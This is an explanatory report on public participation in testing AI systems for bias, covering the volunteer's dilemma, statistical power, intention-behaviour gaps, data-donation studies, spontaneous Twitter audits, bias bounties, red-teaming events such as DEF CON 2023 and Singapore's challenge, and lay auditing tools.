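The volunteer's dilemma, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann published in 1985, shows how a group can leave a job undone even though every member wants someone to do it. For example, suppose the power goes out on a street and one phone call to the electricity company would restore it. Each of N residents decides whether to call without knowing whether the others will. Anyone who calls loses c, and if at least one person calls, every resident gains b, which is larger than c.

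A resident who was sure that a neighbour would call wouldn't bother, and one who was sure that nobody else would call would pick up the phone. In between, suppose that each resident stays silent with probability q. Residents will leave it to chance like this only if calling and waiting are equally good for them. Calling is worth b − c. Waiting is worth b if at least one of the other N − 1 residents calls, which has a probability of 1 − q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives:

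b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

*Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same reasoning to evacuees who pass an injured person. Suppose each person's loss from acting is a tenth of what they would gain, so c/b = 0.1.

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
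|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.3 | 10% |

If a fix is worth ten times the trouble of testing to each user, testing and waiting are equally good only when there is a 90% chance that somebody else will test. That chance has to stay at 90% as the group grows, so each person becomes less likely to test. The model therefore predicts that hardly any of a popular chatbot's millions of users would test it, despite the large benefit to each of them.

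Experiments support part of this. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), researchers have found that people volunteer less in larger groups, but typically haven't found that larger groups fail more often. That is encouraging for jobs that one volunteer can do.

Bias testing often needs many volunteers, which can make the problem worse. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a version in which everyone benefits only if at least k people volunteer. One person's effort then makes a difference only if exactly k − 1 others volunteer. Suppose that a bias test needs 20 testers out of 1,000 users and that the effort of testing is still equivalent to a tenth of the benefit. The chance that exactly 19 others volunteer is at most about 9%, whatever the rate of volunteering. The expected gain from joining is therefore at most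 about 9% of the benefit, which is less than the effort, so users who thought only of themselves and couldn't coordinate would all stay out. But a user who knew that exactly 19 others had signed up would have good reason to join.

Real people don't seem to reason like this. In *Neural computations underlying strategic social decision-making in groups*, 25 participants decided whether to contribute to a shared benefit. They relied less on others when the group needed more help, contributing more when it took four contributors than when it took two.

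Extra volunteers are also useless in the model, since a second call to the electricity company achieves nothing. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* contrasts this with ordinary public goods, where the result keeps improving as more people contribute. Bias testing is usually closer to an ordinary public good, because a second tester may try another language or social group and find something the first missed.

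Users also differ in what they stand to gain or lose by testing. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* points out that when everyone is in the same position, a group that can't communicate has no easy way to settle on one volunteer, and may lose out while its members wait for each other. Settling on one is easier if someone has an obvious reason to go first. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* reports that groups whose members differ can overcome this problem.

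People whose own group is harmed by bias have the most to gain from testing for it. They may also find testing less uncomfortable, since the BiasTestGPT participants who felt uneasy about typing in stereotypes felt most uneasy when they did not belong to the stereotyped group. We might therefore expect affected people to do much of the testing. This could work well, but it would give extra work to the people the bias already harms.

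Some people also test out of curiosity or a sense of duty. Someone who would feel worse about ignoring the problem than about losing half an hour will test regardless of what other users do.

### How many cases it takes to find a difference

Even someone willing to test for bias may be unable to detect it. Suppose a hiring tool gives interviews to 15% of men and 10% of equally qualified women. On average, a man who sends 20 applications would get three interviews and a woman would get two. But with so few applications, chance would give the woman at least as many interviews as the man about 41% of the time. Neither could tell from their own results that the tool was biased.

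The number of cases needed from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at the usual 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For rates of 10% and 15%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 682

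A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so a tester would need about 690 applications from each group. At 20 applications per person, 35 women and 35 men with similar qualifications would have to pool their records. If the rates were 10% and 12.5%, they would need about 2,500 applications from each group.

A stereotyped image is far easier to spot. If an image generator draws a man every time someone asks for a chief executive, the user can see the pattern without statistics. If the generator drew women half the time, ten requests in a row would all produce men only about once in 1,000 tries. The difference between 100% and 50% is ten times as large as the one between 15% and 10%, so it takes far fewer cases to detect.

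A user who is happy to test an image generator may therefore have a good reason not to test a hiring tool. They would probably learn nothing from half an hour of testing it, however much they care about fair hiring.

### How far intentions predict what people do

Worrying about bias, intending to test for it and testing for it are three separate things. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) combined the results of meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies. The correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.42 across 465 studies, and the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was 0.30 across 426 studies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in behaviour that each accounted for, which was about 18% for intentions and 9% for attitudes.

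These were attitudes to the behaviour itself, such as whether regular exercise is good. Worry about bias is less directly related to testing, because someone can be very worried without ever having considered testing for it. The link between worry and testing may well be weaker than 0.30.

Other estimates of the correlation between intentions and behaviour vary somewhat. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an average of 0.53 from 422 studies, while Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found 0.41 for exercise. Even the highest figure leaves more than 70% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

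A correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a campaign persuaded more people to test. For that we need experiments that strengthen some people's intentions and compare their behaviour with other people's. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 such tests. According to McDermott (2016), intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much.

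Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to do something and then don't. Prestwich (2015) describes a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the typical study, 47% of those who intended to act did not, while 7% of those who did not intend to act acted anyway. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite a failure rate of 46% for physical activity.

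If 60 out of 100 people intended to test for bias, and the rates from the health review applied, about 35 would do it. The true number could easily be lower, because people who exercise or go for cancer screening are looking after their own health, whereas bias testers mostly help others. Many studies also rely on people's own reports of what they did. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that intentions and people's sense of control over the behaviour together explained 31% of the variation in behaviour when people reported it themselves, but only 20% when researchers measured it objectively.

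Some people simply forget to act on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb mention an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of only five seconds, and 24% forgot when they also had something else to attend to. People follow through more often when the task is easy, when they feel morally obliged to do it and when they expect to regret not doing it. They follow through less often when the intention is part of how they see themselves and other people have noticed it, apparently because they feel they have already shown what kind of person they are. Someone who announces online that they care about fair AI might therefore feel less need to test it for bias.

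Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable over time. In studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman reviewed in 2022, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for stable intentions and 0.27 for unstable ones. Many people have probably never thought about testing AI before taking a survey about it, so their intentions are likely to be unstable.

The wording of the question also matters. Jekauc and colleagues recommend that a question about intentions specify the same target, action, context and time as the behaviour, for example by asking whether someone will attend a particular class this Friday. The BiasTestGPT statement on willingness, which had an average score of 4.0, specified 15 to 30 minutes of testing but not when it would happen.

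### People who agreed to donate their data

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of people whether they would test AI for bias and then recorded who did. Turnout figures for public testing events don't show how many people had said they would come. The closest measured comparison is data donation, in which researchers ask people to download the records that a platform such as Facebook holds about them and share them with the researchers. Like bias testing, this asks ordinary users to spend time on a computer task for the benefit of others, and researchers can see whether people send the data.

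In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked 913 German Facebook users for two small files and offered them points worth two euros. Of these users, 725 agreed and 345 sent usable files. The paper also summarises a Dutch study by Ohme and colleagues, which asked people for a record of the time they spent on their phones. In *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, Hase and Haim (2024) asked students and members of an online panel in Germany for social media data and offered them a chance to win a 50-euro voucher. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) made a similar request to 769 Hungarians in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*.

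| Study | People asked | Agreed | Donated | Donors per 100 who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues | 913 Facebook users | 79% | 38% | 48 |
| Kmetty and Stefkovics | 769 online panel members | 62% | 21% | 34 |
| Hase and Haim | 345 students | 63% | 20% | 32 |
| Hase and Haim | 2,039 online panel members | 52% | 12% | 23 |
| Ohme and colleagues | 404 survey respondents | 76% | 11% | 15 |

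In all five groups, the number of people who donated was less than half the number who had agreed to. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) write in *Can't get enough data?* that usually no more than 25% of respondents donate after a survey.

Nine months before the real request, the people in the Hungarian study had rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to donate in imaginary studies. Of those who gave the highest score, 34.7% eventually donated, compared with 7.7% of those who gave the lowest. Their answers predicted behaviour to some extent, but even among the most willing, most did not donate.

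Different factors predicted whether people said they would donate and whether they did. People who were more open to new experiences said they were more willing, but were no more likely to donate. Education had no clear effect on willingness but a large effect on donation, with predicted donation rates of under 10% for the least educated and over 30% for graduates. Kmetty and Stefkovics suggest that education may partly reflect technical skill. About a quarter of the people they invited started the upload and never finished it.

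The German study of Facebook users also found technical problems. Of the 41 people who explained why they had not donated after agreeing to, 83% described one, so many had evidently not changed their minds about donating.

Making a task easier should therefore help, but it can be hard to do. Hase and Haim found donation rates of 19% and 16% among students given personal help with requesting or uploading their data, compared with 24% among those given only written instructions. The compulsory help may have put people off, but the study was too small to be sure that it made any difference. *Balancing Richness and Compliance in Digital Trace Data Donations* found that asking for records covering a longer period made more people drop out, largely because the platform took longer to deliver them.

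Appealing to the public good had no visible effect on data donation. Hase and Haim showed half of their panel members a video about how donated data could help society with problems such as fake news, and 12% of each group donated. A company or charity that wants more bias testers may need to do more than tell people that testing is important.

Bias testing needs repeating because developers keep releasing new models, but getting people to come back is even harder. Wedel and Ohme (2026), in *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, offered 2,318 German users five euros for data from one platform and three euros for each additional one, and 297 people (12.8%) donated. When the researchers asked again about six months later, 68% of those donors either did not donate again or did not take part at all. But 68 other people donated for the first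 time, so the donation rate among those still in the study was slightly higher, at 14.0%.

Bias testing might avoid some of the obstacles to data donation. Of the reasons people gave Keusch and colleagues for refusing to donate, 24% were about privacy and 20% about misuse of the data. Testing a chatbot doesn't require people to hand over their personal history, and typing a few prompts is much easier than exporting a Facebook archive.

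Bias testing might do worse in other ways. The donors received a direct request with detailed instructions, and usually some payment or the chance of a prize. Unlike bias testers, they didn't have to decide what to look for or whether a result was unfair. Most belonged to panels whose members regularly answer surveys, and Keusch and colleagues expect the general public to be less willing. We can't use these figures to estimate how many people would test AI for bias, but they are a good reason to expect that far fewer would do it than say they would.

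### Refusing on principle

Some people who decline to test may have concluded, after careful thought, that the work belongs to the company that profits from the product. A user who tests for free saves the company the cost of a paid tester and may make it less likely to hire one. Similarly, diners who want a restaurant's kitchen to be clean don't usually offer to scrub it, and people don't regard this as free-riding on other diners.

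If the company doesn't test either, a user's refusal to test harms someone else, such as an applicant whom a biased tool rejects. Sheeran and Webb describe how people sometimes justify to themselves not doing what they had intended, and "that's the company's job" would be an easy justification. Other users may decline to test because they are resigned to bias, like some of the students Talukdar and Salmani surveyed.

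It is hard to tell principled refusal from free-riding by asking people for their reasons, because a free-rider can give the principled answer and may even believe it. Offering payment wouldn't distinguish the two either. *Determinants of willingness to donate data from social media* reports that payment made people in both Hungary and the United States more willing to donate data. But fair pay should attract both free-riders, because it makes up for their effort, and people who object only to working for nothing.

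A better experiment would keep the tester's time and reward the same and vary who benefits. Researchers could ask a random half of a group to spend 20 unpaid minutes testing a chatbot for its developer, and the other half to do the same for a non-profit that publishes its results. People who object to working for a company's profit should be more willing to help the non-profit, while free-riders should mostly decline either request. Some people might prefer the non-profit only because they trust it more to act on the results. To check this, researchers could add a third group who also test unpaid for the developer, but the developer would pay a fair fee to charity for each test, so it would no longer get the work for free.

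Existing studies cover only parts of this design. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), Swiss residents were very willing to donate their political conversations with chatbots to a non-commercial academic project, and many wrote that they wanted to support research or democracy. When they could set conditions, they often restricted the data to academic use. This suggests that people care who benefits, but the study had no commercial project for comparison, and the donation was hypothetical. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) comes closer to testing the objection to unpaid work because it compares giving data away with selling it. Participants received $1.10 whether or not they agreed to donate, so the payment gave them no reason to agree.

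Keusch and colleagues also found that among people who had agreed to donate their data, those who trusted Facebook less were more likely to complete the task. They suggest that these users wanted to find out what Facebook knew about them. The data went to university researchers, so we don't know whether the same people would have done unpaid work for Facebook.

Group size offers another way to distinguish free-riders from people who think the developer should test for bias. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that free-riders will be less inclined to help if they hear that thousands of others could do the testing. People who think it is the developer's job have no reason to care how many other users there are.

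We could also look at what people will give up to have the company test for bias. Someone who sincerely believes that the developer should test ought to accept a slightly higher price, or support a law that requires testing, even if it delays new products. A person who wants an unbiased chatbot but won't test it, pay more for it or wait longer for it is probably free-riding.

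## How many people take part in public bias testing

Some people test AI for bias without being asked or paid. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise the colleague's face. At the time, Twitter used an algorithm to crop pictures for previews, and the preview showed only Madland.

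Other users began testing the cropping that weekend. They made images with Barack Obama at one end, the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other and a large blank space between them, so only one face would fit in the preview. The preview showed McConnell whichever end each man was on. Anyone with a Twitter account could run this simple matched test. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but Shen and colleagues point out that those tests had missed the problem.

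### Who did the work in four spontaneous audits

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets about this case and three others. The first was ImageNet Roulette, a website that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen created as an art project to expose bias. Visitors uploaded a photo and saw how an AI model labelled the person in it, often offensively. The second was Portrait AI, an app that redrew photos in the style of 18th-century European paintings and often made people of colour look white. The third was the Apple Card, a credit card. The technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns.

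Li and colleagues sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each one contributed, then trained a program that sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy.

| | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who tweeted | 10,160 | 2,286 | 1,226 | 1,687 |
| People who tweeted more than once | 6% | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Tweets that offered evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
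| Tweets that passed on news or information | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Tweets that mainly expressed a reaction | 69% | 13% | 8% | 0.3% |

The remaining tweets proposed explanations or discussed the wider context.

Most people in the cropping case commented without posting a test. About 1,100 of the tweets offered evidence, so even if each came from a different person, only about one participant in nine posted any. Others may have run a test but kept the result to themselves or posted only their reaction.

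The higher shares for ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI don't mean that more people were deliberately looking for bias. Someone who posted that ImageNet Roulette had labeled them a clown and a buffoon counted as offering evidence. Li and colleagues note that many Portrait AI users shared their portraits without trying to audit anything.

The Apple Card was much harder to test. People had to apply for the card, which could affect their credit rating, and then compare their limit with a spouse's. Fewer than 90 tweets contained evidence, and most of the others shared news articles. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination against women, although people continued to report unequal limits.

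In the cropping case, about 94% of participants tweeted once, and the 600 or so who tweeted more often wrote about 16% of the tweets. Tweeting was more concentrated in the Apple Card case, where 13% of participants wrote 39% of the tweets. The most prolific account in that case was a bot that combined headlines from conservative news sites.

Public attention went mostly to people who already had an audience. Eight of the ten people whose tweets drew the most likes and retweets in the cropping case had over 1,000 followers, as did all ten in the Apple Card case. Seven of the ten most frequent posters about cropping had a research or technical background.

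People with such backgrounds often start these audits too. Shen and colleagues list 15 cases, and nine of them began with a researcher, a programmer or someone else who worked with technology. The other six began with groups of users, such as small business owners who suspected that the review site Yelp was biased against businesses that didn't advertise on it. But Shen and colleagues started their list from well-known cases, and a complaint is more likely to become well known if it comes from someone with professional contacts.

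Interest usually faded quickly. Tweets about cropping peaked on the Monday after Madland's Friday post. That day accounted for 30% of all the tweets that Li and colleagues collected over two months. Complaints about Portrait AI never had such a peak. They continued for 20 months, with no more than 102 tweets on any day, no celebrity involvement and very little press coverage.

Li and colleagues argue that even a single angry tweet can be useful, because thousands of such tweets together attract journalists and regulators. That is plausible, but their data can't separate the effect of thousands of small accounts from that of a few famous ones.

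### Offering prizes for the same search

In 2021, Twitter held a contest to find more biases in its cropping algorithm, which it had already partly retired. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), the contest was open for a week to anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies. The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totaled $7,000.

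Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) reports that Twitter's team had received eight contest entries by the last evening and about four times as many by the next morning. That is only about 32 entries, some of them from teams, for a contest with prizes. By comparison, the same algorithm had prompted 10,160 people to tweet and led to about 1,100 tweets with evidence.

One likely reason is that entering took far more work than tweeting. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) explain in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* that entrants had to submit working code, describe their methods, argue that the harm mattered and suggest a score for their own entry. The timing may also have reduced participation, because the contest came ten months after the original outcry, when the worst of the problem was already public knowledge and fewer users were still seeing cropped pictures.

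The prizes were small for that much work. They averaged about $220 per entry, and most entrants received nothing. In *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril estimates that $7,000 would pay a software engineer for about two weeks, but a member of Twitter's ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". The average reward for reporting a security flaw is over $10,000. Kayser-Bril argues that bias contests pay less because companies have weaker legal and commercial reasons to find bias.

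Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the winning entries. The first showed that the cropping algorithm favoured younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Others showed that it rarely focused on people with white hair, and that it favoured English over Arabic text in memes and emojis with lighter skin. The remaining winning entry showed that adding a border to an image could avoid the cropping.

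The five winners were a PhD student in computer science, a company, a machine-learning engineer, an electrical engineer who researched technology and human rights, and an anonymous entrant. Twitter says some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, and Kayser-Bril mentions that one entrant was still in high school.

### Later bounties and their winners

Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes run between 2021 and 2024, all by organisations in the United States. They describe the prizes and, where they could, the winners, but don't say how many people entered the four programmes after Twitter's.

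The US Department of Defense ran the bias-testing contest with the largest prize fund, $24,000. For six weeks in 2024, any member of the public in the United States could question a chatbot and report discriminatory answers without writing code. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first prize. The chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

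In some of these contests, entrants did not look for bias in an existing system. Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit, asked entrants to build a model that labelled artificial faces by skin tone, gender and age. Humane Intelligence, another non-profit, held one contest on detecting extremist propaganda and another on choosing sites for planting trees. Counting everyone who entered a "bias bounty" would therefore overstate how many people have tested for social bias.

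Almost all the known winners had quantitative backgrounds. Humane Intelligence's first contest had a beginners' level, where entrants wrote prompts by hand, but its winners still came mostly from fields such as data science, mathematics and engineering. People with these backgrounds may be better at these contests. They may also be the only people who hear about them or think they could win.

In 2024, the AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists, organised an event that paid bounties for individual findings instead of awarding a few competition prizes. AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* calls it the first event to pay for bias findings this way. Participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't mention, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

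Public bias testing could take many hours. Farley, in *GRT2 Review*, describes filing six reports in one day, testing prompts on a phone during dinner and then working on the reports for a few more hours. Four of the six had earned a reward by closing time. One report needed nine more examples and the percentage of answers the model got wrong, which is far more work than most users would do after noticing a stereotype.

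Humane Intelligence closed the last bias bounty on its own website in November 2025 and planned to move the programme to Zindi, a platform for data science contests, in 2026. The move may attract more entrants, but they will probably be the same kind of technical people who already win. Other public contests focus on different dangers. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI’s Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* criticises OpenAI's contest for emphasising hypothetical worst cases over harms that are already happening.

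### A queue of 2,500 people at DEF CON

The largest public testing event in these records took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. It was a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants attacked chatbots with words instead of code (Michigan Public, 2023).

The organisers' presentation, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, reports that 2,244 people took part over two and a half days. About 2,500 had queued before the doors opened, so at least about 250 must have left without taking part. The three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

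According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, participants included 220 community college students and others from groups that new technology often leaves out. They made up about a tenth of the participants, and SeedAI, one of the organisers, paid to fly them in from 18 states.

Participants and chatbots exchanged 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, an average of 73 messages per person. About half of these were chatbot replies, so a typical participant may have written around 37 prompts. The presentation gives an average of 3.82 conversations per person, but its totals give 7.8.

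Participants at the event could choose among 21 challenges, CyberScoop reports, and two were directly about demographic bias. One was to make a chatbot claim that some groups were less valuable than others, and the other was to make it state a false stereotype. Together they accounted for 1,493 conversations, or 8.5% of the total. This is close to the 9.5% expected if people had chosen challenges at random, so participants didn't especially avoid the subject. The most popular challenge, with 2,350 conversations, was to extract a hidden credit card number.

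The least popular challenge, with only 191 conversations, asked participants to show that a chatbot treated similar questions about a majority and a minority group differently because it was overcorrecting for bias. This was the challenge most like a proper bias test. Comparing two sets of answers takes more patience than provoking one bad reply, though the narrow focus on overcorrection may also have discouraged people.

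A single chatbot reply can reveal a stereotype. OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) describes a participant named Davis, whose conversation with a chatbot involved a historically Black college. The chatbot suggested that she tell her parents she could run fast and dance well. "That's good — it means that I broke it," she said.

### Half a day in Singapore and twelve days online

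Singapore's government organised an exercise entirely about bias. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), a report by IMDA, the government agency that regulates the country's digital media, describes its two rounds. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tested four language models in person in Singapore. In December, 308 people from seven countries tested them online.

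The experts knew about subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and the organisers didn't expect them to know much about AI. They received training and instructions to write like ordinary users rather than hackers. In one suggested prompt, the user asks how to tell the boss that the company perhaps shouldn't keep a new colleague who might soon become pregnant.

An earlier contest at an American university also required little technical skill. Penn State invited its students and faculty to a four-day "Bias-a-thon" in November 2023, and they submitted more than 80 prompts that produced biased results. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024) analyses a Bias-a-thon with 52 participants at an unnamed American university, probably Penn State. Participants could enter from home by posting a screenshot and a short explanation. If this was Penn State's contest, well under 1%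 of those eligible took part, so making a contest easy to enter doesn't guarantee a large turnout.

| Event | People | Time available | Accepted findings | Findings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, in person | 54 | half a day | 1,335 | 25 |
| Singapore, online | 308 | 12 days | 1,887 | 6 |
| University Bias-a-thon | 52 | 4 days | 75 | 1.4 |
| DEF CON 2023, all subjects | 2,244 | 2½ days | 2,702 | 1.2 |

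The experts in Singapore each produced about four times as many accepted findings in half a day as the online participants did in 12 days. They had more relevant knowledge, had attended preparatory workshops and were in a room with others doing the same task. Online participants could log in whenever they liked, and some may have stayed for only a few minutes.

The other rows are only roughly comparable because each event had its own rules. Singapore's points system rewarded people for finding many examples with as few prompts as possible, while DEF CON's challenges ranged from arithmetic to computer security.

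Before the in-person event, the Singapore experts also helped decide what counted as bias, with each country's group choosing the kinds that most concerned it. The Indian group put caste first, the South Korean group included physical appearance, and the Vietnamese group included age, because people there often favour the old over the young. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a similar attempt to involve people whom standard tests may overlook, in which communities in Sub-Saharan Africa tested image generators.

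### Whose harms count in a bounty

Twitter's contest gave an entry more points if the bias affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation, told Tech Brew that this would discourage entrants from investigating harms to small groups, such as trans people, but praised Twitter for giving extra points to entries that covered more than one marginalised community. Twitter's team seems to have found the scoring too rigid, because it added "honorable mentions" for important findings that had scored too low to win.

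Some researchers who had entered the contest were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. They and others held two workshops in 2022 to discuss how bias bounties should work. Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) report in *Bound by the Bounty* that nine teams of about three to five people took part, each for three hours. The participants were all volunteers attending a conference on fairness in computing.

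Participants questioned whether a company should run a bounty on its own product, because the company would decide what counted as fair and how serious each harm was. One team pointed out that audits cost money, that finding harms creates legal risks and that queer users are too few to matter much to a company's revenue. Another team said, "we don't want random tech companies to have ownership of this," and suggested that companies could provide the tools while trusted local organisations, such as youth centres, looked after the data.

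Some objections applied to bounties no matter who ran them. A bounty invites people to improve a system, but one team said that often a company shouldn't be building the system at all. A proposal from the workshops would have researchers and affected communities run bounties, and would let the communities veto a system entirely.

Six of the nine teams discussed risks to the people who take part. Someone who reports how an AI system treats gay users may have to reveal that they are gay, which could be dangerous for a teenager whose parents don't know. Testers also have to read insults about people like themselves. One team asked, "Are bug bounties exploitative?" People outside the insulted group can find the work uncomfortable too, as some BiasTestGPT participants did. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines the psychological harm to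 people who test for stereotypes about their own group and the possible benefits, such as a sense of protecting their community.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't be effective unless the affected communities own them. This goes further than their evidence, since only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives, and one team called bounties a nice way to open up the search for bias. Entrants in Twitter's contest found biases involving age, disability and Arabic script, even though the company controlled it. But the results of a company-run contest leave out any biases that people chose not to report because they didn't trust the company.

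Other people may face greater obstacles than the participants described. The participants could all attend an academic conference and knew enough about technology to criticise AI systems, yet three teams still thought bounties were too hard for people without technical skills.

### Why turnout is a poor measure of willingness

To calculate what share of people are willing to test, we need to know how many knew they had the chance. Three hundred testers could be three-quarters of the 400 people who received an invitation, or one in 10,000 of the three million who saw an advertisement. Most records of public testing include only the people who turned up.

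Twitter had about 200 million daily users, according to Tech Brew, so the 10,160 people who tweeted about the cropping problem were roughly one in 20,000. At most one in 180,000 posted evidence of it. For Portrait AI, fewer than one person tweeted for every 800 installs of the Android app.

These figures probably understate people's willingness to test, perhaps by a lot. Most Twitter users may never have heard about the cropping problem. Those who had could see that others were already testing it, and the volunteer's dilemma predicts that this would make them less likely to test it themselves. Li and colleagues searched for tweets by keyword, so they would also have missed people who used other words or posted elsewhere.

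Their choice of cases has the opposite effect. They picked four audits that many people had joined, and a study like this leaves out users who post a biased result and get no replies. An ordinary complaint about an AI system probably attracts far fewer people than any of these audits did.

Turnout at organised events is even less informative about the public. People at DEF CON had already chosen to attend a hacker conference, and Michigan Public interviewed a student, David Karnowski, who had gone specifically for the AI contest. The long queue shows that more people wanted to test than the event could handle, but not how many people outside the conference would have joined. In Singapore, partner institutions helped choose the experts for the in-person round.

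A better method would be to invite a random sample of a chatbot's users to test it and count how many do, as researchers have done with requests for people's data. The company could also calculate how often users press the feedback or report button, because it knows how many people use the chatbot and how many complain. But it would have to separate complaints about bias from those about wrong or unhelpful answers. Even an exact reporting rate wouldn't show how many people would be willing to test, because users who report a stereotype may have come across it without looking for one.

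## What ordinary users find when they test, and what companies do with it

Records of public testing show how many people took part, but not whether their testing was useful. To judge that, researchers at American universities have asked ordinary users to look for bias and examined the results. The researchers have also asked people who build AI what they do with such findings.

### What lay testers find

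In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) had 23 people search for bias alone and in groups. In a video call of about an hour, each participant searched Google Images while thinking aloud. They began with five searches that the researchers expected to return biased pictures, such as mostly white women for a librarian and mostly Western, Christian ceremonies for a wedding, and then tried ideas of their own. Participants then spent 14 days keeping a diary of possible bias in anything they used online. Some later joined workshops of three to five people to discuss a few of the diary reports.

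Participants usually noticed the biases the researchers had in mind, and many noticed others, such as the absence of disabled people from the wedding pictures. The diaries produced 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searching and 74 from ordinary use. Only 77 described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm. The researchers had encouraged people to report cases they weren't sure about, so we would expect some weak reports.

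Lay testers can also find problems that experts have missed. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes a test of Perspective API, which scores how toxic comments are and is used by publishers such as The New York Times to moderate discussions. Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford built IndieLabel for people without technical training. The tester first rates about 20 comments, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". In about 30 seconds, IndieLabel trains a model to predict how that person would rate a much larger collection. The tester then chooses a topic, sees where Perspective API disagrees with the predicted ratings, and picks examples for a report to the developer.

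An audit of several topics took about half an hour. The 17 testers found the same kinds of problems as earlier expert audits. They also raised issues that the experts hadn't, such as the program flagging too many comments about race or sexual assault, and flagging slurs that the groups they targeted now use for themselves.

This is good evidence that testing by lay people can be worthwhile, because their findings can be compared with the expert audits. However, IndieLabel predicts most of a tester's opinions from 20 answers, so some apparent disagreements with Perspective API may be prediction errors. Testers can catch these errors by reading the comments themselves.

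Lam thinks developers could adapt the method to a tool that rates job applicants. Testers would need a set of applications with the tool's scores, and the applicants suing Workday have had little success getting such data.

In the third study, *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The study's website, also called WeAudit, shows the pictures from two prompts side by side, offers examples of biased pictures, and shows which topics other testers have covered. The study lasted three weeks, but the students did their testing in a single 40-minute session, which produced 164 reports.

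Comparing prompts seems to have helped users notice bias. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts.

We can't tell how much the website improved the testing, because no group worked without it. Students who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt (r = 0.77), but many of those reports were variations on the examples. One student viewed an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately submitted reports about professional and unprofessional headshots. The total of 164 therefore overstates how much the students discovered on their own.

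### Where experience helps and where it misleads

Participants in the study by DeVos and colleagues often looked for biases they knew from their own lives. A bisexual participant wanted to see more female couples among the wedding pictures. One workshop discussed searches for "person with disability", which returned mostly wheelchairs and canes. A participant said such results had misled their family when a child was being assessed for autism.

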